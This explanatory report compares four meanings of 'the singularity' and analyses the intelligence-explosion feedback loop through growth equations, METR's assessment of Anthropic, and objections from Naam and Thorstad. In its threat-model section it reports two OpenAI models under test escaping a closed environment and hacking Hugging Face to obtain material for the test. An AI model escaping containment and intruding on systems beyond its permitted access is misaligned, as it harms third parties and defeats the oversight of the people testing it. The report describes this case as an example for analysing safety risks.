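# How the definition of the singularity changes which alignment problems matter most

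## Four meanings of "the singularity"

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history at which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes human life so fast or so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide. The idea dates to the 1950s, and the term now refers to at least four things: AI that improves itself in a runaway loop, a future that people can no longer predict or understand, economic growth far above anything on record, and a gradual change across society in which institutions stop answering to people. These could happen together or separately, and each would cause harm in a different way, so anyone deciding which safety research to fund or which law to pass has to know which one a speaker means.

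### Who said what in 2026

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity was near or had arrived, but their statements were inconsistent. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the close of Google's developer conference in May that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October that it had begun. In December Altman described it as still ahead, saying the world was on its "eve".

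The meaning of "the singularity" probably shifted between July and December, since AI did not go backwards in that time. Altman's quoted words in July name no process, only the moment that he and his colleagues used to joke about over lunch. The statement that AI can now improve itself is ABC News' interpretation, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In the December interview, which Sanders (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, "full RSI" was still ahead. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means that AI contributes to the development of its successors; "full" RSI would need no human input. In the same interview, Altman also worried about models that people cannot understand, and wanted governments to limit how far AI intelligence exceeds human intelligence.

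Hassabis used the term more loosely, telling Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that it "means the era that we're in". This definition describes a period and includes no loop or threshold. He conceded in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he had picked provocative words to hurry governments and economists along, and that AI so far showed only "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make engineers more productive. He still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work, around 2030. Every's *Notes from the foothills of the singularity* gives his estimate of its effect as ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, a claim about society and the economy more than about machines.

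Clark was the most explicit of the three. In his lecture, published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology as a whole until people struggle to keep up. As evidence, he cited AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, AI-designed viruses and drug candidates, and AI systems operating laboratory equipment. He then spent much of the lecture on how countries might share the gains.

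One short text can combine several meanings. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) opens by declaring humanity "past the event horizon". In physics, an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and no signal from inside it can get out, so the phrase suggests a future that nobody can see into. Yet the essay forecasts AI that finds novel insights in 2026, robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and people who still swim in lakes in the 2030s. It describes AI's help with AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and all of technological progress as "one smooth curve". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) takes the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is a fair reading of the essay's argument but not what the metaphor means.

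### How the word got its meanings

The confusion is about as old as the word. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him, *John von Neumann* (1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about technology's "ever accelerating progress" and about "changes in the mode of human life". Together these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. It directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science, so the subject is at least partly how people live and what they care about. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, and he does not make clear which speaker used the word "singularity".

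In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes this argument at length. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem, but some later quotations, including the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, stop just before it.

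Despite the danger, Good (1965) begins the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also raised the problem of unpredictability, writing that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, combined earlier ideas about the singularity at a NASA symposium in 1993. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Any of these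 would make progress much faster, which could include creating still more intelligent beings on still shorter timescales. Vinge called this a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". He had seen a smaller version of this problem in science fiction, where careful writers had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead but now found it only a few decades away.

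Vinge's essay contains a cause (superhuman intelligence), a dynamic (the runaway) and a consequence (people cannot see past it). He never quite settled which was central. He called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" in one place and said the same of the "intellectual runaway" in another. But he was clear that fast technical progress alone would not count. He thought von Neumann had still been considering "normal progress", which without superhuman minds would end in a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. Clark quoted Vinge to the IMF, but the speed-up of science that Clark described would not by itself meet Vinge's criterion.

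The best-known popular version centres on speed. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. His argument rests on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Lily pads that cover less than one percent of a lake, for example, can fill it after seven more doublings. Kurzweil held that the rate of technological progress itself doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would therefore contain about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of its early years. In his account, growth rates stay finite but would look vertical to "unenhanced biological humanity". He expected people to merge with their technology, which would let them keep up.

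Kurzweil also quoted Ulam's sentence, but he replaced the words about "changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis. The remaining words were about technology, and Kurzweil explained them as a statement about exponential growth, although Ulam had written only that progress was accelerating. The omitted words are the part of the sentence closest to a worry that returned in the 2020s, about human institutions changing their character without any single machine taking over.

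### Three schools that conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superhuman AI, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
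| Event horizon | Human brains produced all progress so far; technology that improves on them will make a future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows fast | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

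The three core claims support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, technology may well come to improve on the human mind. If it does, the improved minds can develop better technology, including still better minds, and the world after that point will probably be stranger than a linear extrapolation from the past would suggest.

The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose, for illustration, that smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2045. Under strong accelerating change, there are 27 more doublings by 2099, which multiply the number of transistors by about 134 million. But the two-year doubling time comes from human engineers, who think at the speed of neurons. If AI designers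 worked a hundred times faster and nothing else slowed them down, a doubling would take about a week, and all 27 would take less than seven months. Under the strong intelligence explosion, the progress forecast for 2099 would therefore arrive around 2046. According to the strong event horizon, both forecasts are worthless, since the outcome after 2045 depends on the choices of minds that the forecaster cannot match. This objection also applies to the intelligence explosion itself, because "superhuman minds will go on improving themselves until physics stops them" is a prediction about superhuman minds.

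These definitions affect how people can plan. Someone who expects progress to follow a smooth curve can set a date and prepare for it. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has to be ready before AI can improve itself without human help, because there may be no time afterwards. Under the strict event horizon definition, people cannot plan for what comes after the singularity and can only decide whether to enter it.

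Yudkowsky was wrong to credit Vinge with coining the word. Ulam had used it in print 35 years before Vinge's essay, which quotes Ulam's sentence. Yudkowsky also took the event horizon to be the word's original meaning, though Vinge gave the runaway at least as much weight. Yudkowsky's test for other definitions, that a thesis needs premises and conclusions, is more useful than his history. Some enthusiasts had defined the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it slows, and he found that nothing followed from that definition.

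### Longer lists

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings from the literature:

- accelerating change, with economic growth and social change linked to it
- technology that speeds up the development of better technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a prediction horizon
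- a phase transition to new forms of organisation
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection pays more and more but makes the whole system unstable until it reaches a crisis
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow
- infinite progress in finite time

Sandberg noted that few people, if any, believe in the last of these nine meanings, yet it does a lot of damage. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Some critics dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical can become infinite, but their objection doesn't apply to the other eight meanings.

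Sandberg thought the major groupings were the same three that Yudkowsky had named. He added that any version can vary in scope and speed. A singularity may be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing. It may happen at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

One of his simplest models shows how much the meanings can differ, because superintelligence emerges in it without an intelligence explosion or accelerating change. Human intelligence stays constant at *X* while machine intelligence grows linearly, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*, so machines overtake people at *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b*. The change may still feel sudden, because people barely notice differences between machines far below their own level but notice every difference near it.

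The phase transition deserves more attention than it usually gets. Sandberg's examples come from biology, where cells merged into organisms and organisms into societies without any one part needing to become exceptionally intelligent. The parts keep their differences but often come to depend on the whole, and control over them starts rudimentary and tightens as they specialise.

In the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Amnon Eden and his co-editors instead looked for what the many versions of the singularity have in common, and identified three elements, which were acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This definition describes the literature up to then well, but using it in 2026 to decide which scenarios count would leave out too much. A slow loss of human influence might involve no discontinuity and no single superintelligence, and still leave people unable to change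 course.

### The four meanings

Four definitions cover most of what people argue about at the end of 2026.

- An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in AI capability because AI systems design better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the wider term. It applies as soon as AI contributes to its successors, and the process may fizzle out without ever becoming an explosion.
- The incomprehensibility horizon is the point past which people can no longer predict or understand what more intelligent systems do. It is the event horizon without the word "absolutely", so it can come earlier in one field than in another.
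- An economic growth singularity is growth in output that keeps accelerating. Its usual practical threshold, "explosive growth", is world output rising by 30% or more a year, which would double the world economy about every two years and eight months.
- Diffuse transformation is deep change spread across many systems and institutions, with no single machine or moment that causes it.

Diffuse transformation has no school of its own in Yudkowsky's scheme, but it descends from Ulam's "mode of human life" and Sandberg's phase transition. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind's in-house institute, takes a related view, proposing that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. The essay calls this the next "intelligence explosion", a much broader use of the term than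 Good's, because his argument starts from a single machine that outdoes everybody, and a society of agents and people may contain no such machine.

This report groups accelerating change, the oldest of these ideas, with economic growth. Sandberg defined the two together, and Kurzweil applied acceleration to the size of the economy as well as to technology. The practical reason for grouping them is that economists have estimates of output going back a long way, while there is no agreed unit for the pace of technological change. Kurzweil's "years of progress" depend on what he counts as progress.

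The drawback of pairing science with output is that science could speed up, as Clark believes it has, while output lags behind. Altman suggested in the December interview that AI might lower gross domestic product (GDP) while making people much better off, because it makes things so cheap. If he is right, growth figures would not show an acceleration that everyone could feel.

### Alignment, threat models and governance levers

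Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims that the people responsible for them, or people in general, would endorse. Those two groups can want different things. Altman defined the goal as AI that acts on what "we collectively really want over the long-term", and gave social media feeds as an example of failure because their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling, at the expense of what those people would want on reflection. Such a feed is aligned with a company that wants its users to scroll, but Altman called it misaligned because he was considering what people in general want. Much of the argument over diffuse transformation concerns this difference between the two groups, while the classic worry about an intelligence explosion is that the system would serve neither.

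A threat model is a specific account of how harm comes about, including who or what acts, by which steps, and with what result. OpenAI disclosed an example in July 2026. According to ABC News, OpenAI was testing two of its models when they escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as a possible source of material for completing the test. The actors are the models, the steps are the escape and the intrusion, and the result is a break-in that no person ordered. "AI could be dangerous" is too general to be a threat model because it doesn't identify where safeguards are needed.

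A governance lever is a measure that a government, company or institution can take to change how AI is built or used. In June 2026, for example, President Donald Trump signed an order requesting that AI companies let the federal government evaluate their products before wider release. Such a measure applies to one model at one moment, so it is useful if the threat is a single dangerous system, but much less so if the threat is the combined effect of a million deployments that each look harmless.

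### Four questions for each definition

To see how a definition changes priorities, one can put the same questions to each.

1. What would people measure to tell whether it is happening? Candidates include the speed of AI research, the share of AI work that experts can still check, world output, and the number of decisions that still need a human being.
2. How long do people have to react? The answer could be weeks or decades, and it decides whether they can correct mistakes as they go or must have their safeguards ready beforehand.
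3. Who or what gains power? It might be an AI system, the company that runs it, the owners of capital, or nobody in particular.
4. Which human check fails first? A check is any point at which people can notice that something is wrong and stop it, such as a code review, a safety test, a court, an election or a strike.

Which question to ask about a given fact depends on which of the four meanings you use. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion would ask whether the extra code brings the next model forward, and by how much. Someone watching for the incomprehensibility horizon would ask how much of the code any person at Anthropic has read and understood. An economist would ask whether it leads to goods and services that customers pay for, or is held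 up by slower work. For diffuse transformation, the code itself matters much less than whether a company that needs fewer engineers also has fewer employees who could refuse to build something.

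## Intelligence explosion: how the feedback loop works and how strong it is

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a machine that beats every person at every intellectual task. The loop that researchers study in 2026 starts much earlier, as soon as AI does some of the work of building its successor, and people may keep doing most of the rest for a long time. This loop may speed up progress modestly and then fade, or it may keep accelerating. The outcome depends mainly on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long each round takes.

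### Once round the loop

At a large AI company, researchers and many copies of the company's own models work together to improve the next model, for example by finding a training method that gets more out of the same data. They write code to try an idea and then run experiments on small models, which uses computing power ("compute"). Most ideas fail. The company puts the ones that work into a large training run, trains the resulting model further on particular skills, tests it, and uses it for the company's own research. The feedback loop closes if the new model is a better researcher than the old one, because the next round then begins with more research labour.

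AI is much better at some of these steps than at others. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude can find its own method for a vaguely specified engineering problem, and it can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. It is still far behind them at judging which goals are worth pursuing. Anthropic also reports about eight times as much code per engineer as before, but says this overstates the productivity gain. AI-written code can be wordier than human code, and engineers now produce small programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

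Counting the hours that AI works has similar problems. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of agent runtime for every human working day in its research organisation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* but warn that it does not measure effective research labour. OpenAI's compute had grown over the same period, and people still steered the work.

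### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of the loop borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how research turns into technology. Toby Ord of Oxford University sets out the AI version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of a given amount of compute, and let *L* stand for research labour. The speed of progress is then

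dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where ^ means "to the power of" and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they get in one another's way or discover the same things. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount to *A* each year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total. For any β above zero, a research team that never grows makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms.

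Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute available for research, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = k · A^r, with k = δ · C^λ and r = 1 + λ − β

if *C* stays constant. Better software helps by adding researchers (the λ in the exponent), and every advance also uses up some of the easier ideas (the β). If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before.

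With k = 1 and A = 1 at the start, the numbers look like this:

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | A at t = 4 | A at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 19 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 3,125 | no finite value |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The infinitely many doubling times add up to 5, so *A* goes to infinity at t = 5. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and *A* grows without limit but is finite at every time. At r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. At t = 1, *A* is about 2.5 for r = 0.8, 2.7 for r = 1 and 3.1 for r = 1.2.

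Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to follow the curve all the way to infinity. A model of this kind can describe growth well for a long time and then fail, as exponential models of population do when food runs out. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. Li and colleagues note that this curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though a real population must stay finite.

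The size of *r* for real AI research is disputed. As an illustration, Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work by Chan and others, which gives r = 1.39. A λ of 1.40 is odd, since duplicated effort should keep it at 1 or below. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, *r* is 0.99 and the model no longer produces an explosion. But it may be wrong to change λ without also changing β. In Jones's model, if research effort grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by λ/β percent a year, so we can estimate the ratio from long-run data better than we can estimate either number. Keeping the ratio and setting λ to 1 gives β = 0.72 and r = 1.28, which again produces an explosion.

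The equation also leaves out intelligence. *A* measures how efficiently AI can do work it can already do, so Ord describes the result as a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also choose to make their successors smarter.

### Generation time

In the equation, improvements feed back instantly, but in practice a better training method doesn't help research until someone has trained a model with it. Ord therefore models progress as a series of steps and calls the time each step takes its generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

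If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so *A* cannot reach infinity in that period, however large the gains. Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up to infinity.

Suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^A. *A* then grows extremely fast, but there is never a singularity, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, there is a singularity. How quickly the rounds shorten matters more here than how much each one adds to *A*.

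The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simpler example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI now runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years. The fifth also takes 0.25 years and ends at year 4, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on there are four doublings a year, so speed rises 16-fold every year. Three months is about how long it takes to train a new leading model, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). If the minimum were one month, computers would be 64 times as fast by year 4, and speed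 would then rise 4,096-fold a year. Any minimum doubling time rules out the singularity, but whether anybody could keep up depends on how long that minimum is.

Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on how short the loop can get. Some loops are extremely short, since an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around its own model in seconds. But those tools are a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and without a better model the improvements soon run out. Designing a better main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different mathematical model, in which improvements arrive at random times. A fixed delay before each improvement takes effect prevents an explosion in their model, although growth remains faster than exponential.

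Ord finds it plausible that human research first drives steady exponential growth, and that the growth rate then climbs as AI takes over the research and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate, and would finally level off as the technology nears its limits. On this view, an intelligence explosion is the transition between the two exponential rates, and it ends long before any limit to intelligence.

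### Software, chips and factories

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, whereas Good wrote as though there were only one. AI can improve software, design better chips, or build more chips. These loops would probably start in that order and then run at the same time, which gives three types of intelligence explosion, driven by software alone, by software and chip design, or by all three loops.

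| Type of explosion | What AI must automate | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | About 10^13-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and the design of chips and chip-making technology | Many months to refit factories and make a stock of new chips | About 75% | A further 10^6-fold |
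| Full-stack | All of that, plus mining, construction and chip production, with robots | Years to build a chip factory | About 90% | A further 10^5-fold on Earth |

"Effective compute" is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. In recent years, a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute has produced an advance about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. If that pattern continued, the software loop alone could produce up to about four more such advances.

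The percentages depend on how many times output doubles when research input doubles, which is the ratio λ/β in the growth equation. Progress accelerates if this ratio exceeds 1. For software, Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2, which gives the r = 1.2 of the worked example when β is 1. The range around that estimate, 0.4 to 3.6, also includes loops that fade quickly. The odds are better for an AI-technology explosion because each doubling of hardware research inputs has in the past produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. They are better still for a full-stack explosion, where robots can build everything, including more robots. Doubling the number of robots then doubles output, and any improvement in robot technology adds to that. All three percentages assume full automation and set aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

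Even if the software feedback loop is weak, an intelligence explosion could still come later from a "full-stack" loop that also includes chips and factories. It would be slower and would involve different people. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. A full-stack explosion would need a large industrial base and could favour China and the Gulf states.

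### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on the software loop. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

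METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

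The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison across companies understates its progress. METR did not determine which explanation is right.

Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, made before the data included the newest internal models, was about 1.7. He concedes that someone who saw only public models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

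METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace by about 70% on the 1.9 estimate and about 30% on the 1.4 estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life".

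Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The benchmark trend is public, but the reasons for attributing it mostly to AI are not. METR adds that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

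Even with these gaps, the assessment is better evidence than a company's claims about itself. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR also disagreed with the company in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

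### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress may require a much larger increase in research labour. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If the two had contributed equally in the past, and training compute kept growing at its usual rate, software would have to advance three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour when experimental compute is fixed. Tripling the rate of software progress then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much faster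 software would have to advance, she estimates that doubling the overall rate would take four to nine times as much labour.

The amount of labour AI has to add then rises over time, because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Cotra roughly estimates that keeping up the doubled pace for months takes a tenfold gain. She points out that this is more than giving each researcher ten assistants, since a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done. It is closer to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from their internal models, which is consistent with her estimate, though people are not very reliable judges of their own productivity.

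The tenfold figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, and equal contributions from software and compute, software needs to advance 1.8 times as fast. That takes about 3.2 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The figure depends just as much on the square root. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, so that extra labour was useless without extra compute, no amount of AI labour could have doubled the pace. METR's finding, if its attribution to AI is right, is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck at the present scale.

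Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether the acceleration will compound is a separate question from how fast progress is now.

### When faster progress sustains itself

METR compared the present rate of progress with its past rate to find out whether progress is faster. Testing whether the loop sustains itself would require keeping the number of people and the amount of compute constant and checking whether each doubling of capability still came sooner than the last. No company has run this experiment, and none has much reason to, since holding back people and chips would give rivals an advantage.

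AI progress can speed up without a feedback loop, because one good invention can raise the pace for a while even if AI did not help to produce it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appear to be the cause.

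A loop can also speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself. In the earlier case of r = 0.8, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1, if research labour suddenly became ten times as large as it would otherwise have been, progress would at first be 6.3 times as fast (10^0.8). Each doubling of *A* would still take 15% longer than the one before, so progress would slow, but it would not return to its original pace until *A* had grown 10,000-fold. This is not an explosion by the strict definition, but people living through it would have trouble telling it apart from one.

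Ord makes a similar point about a simple speed-up. If AI made research ten times as fast without otherwise changing the curve of progress, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He thinks this could already be dangerously fast. A threat model that begins only when the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining would leave out this risk.

### Objections from Naam and Thorstad

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argues that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He has long doubted that it could, because he thinks the difficulty of designing a better mind grows faster than minds' ability to design. One way to read his figure in terms of the growth equation is that each doubling of research input yields only 0.1 to 0.2 doublings of output. That would be well below 0.4, the bottom of the range that Davidson and colleagues use.

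If the loop is this weak, the burst in the earlier example almost vanishes. With λ = 0.2 and β = 1, ten times as much labour makes progress only 1.6 times as fast at first, and the pace is back to normal before *A* has even doubled. Such a loop alone can't easily explain a near-doubling of the overall pace that has lasted about a year. Still, Naam's conclusion could be consistent with METR's assessment, because the growth equation holds compute constant, while AI companies keep buying more of it and can run more AI researchers each month. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains models, which is separate from the compute that runs AI researchers. Unlike a self-sustaining software loop, progress that depends on a growing supply of chips would slow down once the purchases stopped growing.

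In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises more general doubts about the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. That would require very fast growth to continue for a long time, and he argues that the claim's supporters have not offered strong enough evidence for such an extraordinary conclusion.

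One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep the density of computer chips doubling every two years as it had in the early 1970s. Each researcher became less productive, but this does not show that a feedback loop in chip research would fade. Harder ideas would stop an explosion only if the difficulty rose fast enough to cancel the extra labour. An 18-fold increase is a little more than four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times in the same period, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. That is close to what Davidson and colleagues report for computing power per dollar. They expect a lower figure for purely intellectual work, because past gains also depended on money and equipment.

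Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a steady rate while their hardware improved exponentially. Ord objects to this kind of evidence because chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord shows that the condition for a singularity is the same on both scales, since a quantity and its logarithm either both grow without limit or both stay finite. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't show that the opposite is true, because neither scale measures how much a better player, or a better model, speeds up research.

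His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a tenth of the work on a new model cannot go any faster, AI can never speed up the whole process more than tenfold. That tenth might be waiting for experiments or deciding which goals to pursue. METR found no obvious bottleneck of this kind for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details, and a one-year forecast is weak evidence about the increase of several orders of magnitude that Thorstad disputes. His doubts are much stronger against an explosion that reaches vastly superhuman intelligence than against a tenfold speed-up.

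### Why local measurements cannot settle it

More data of the kind METR collected would help, but Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude an explosion. If the speed of progress is a general function of the current level, dA/dt = f(A), then the time needed to climb from the present level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over all higher levels. There is a singularity only if this total is finite, and no AI has reached most of those levels. A company might measure *r* = 1.2 today and find that returns collapse at the next level, when good training data run out. Or it might measure 0.8 and see the loop strengthen once models learn to choose research goals as well as people do.

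Growth rates can also keep rising without capability becoming infinite at any finite date. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Someone who assumed the equation dA/dt = kA^r would conclude that *r* is above 1 and that capability will become infinite at a finite date. But if the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, which is faster than any exponential but always finite. Ord accepts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also track whether those returns are rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

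The choice of measure can mislead as well. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Ord points out that this number could go to infinity because a system had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. That system might still be unable to run its own research because it lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

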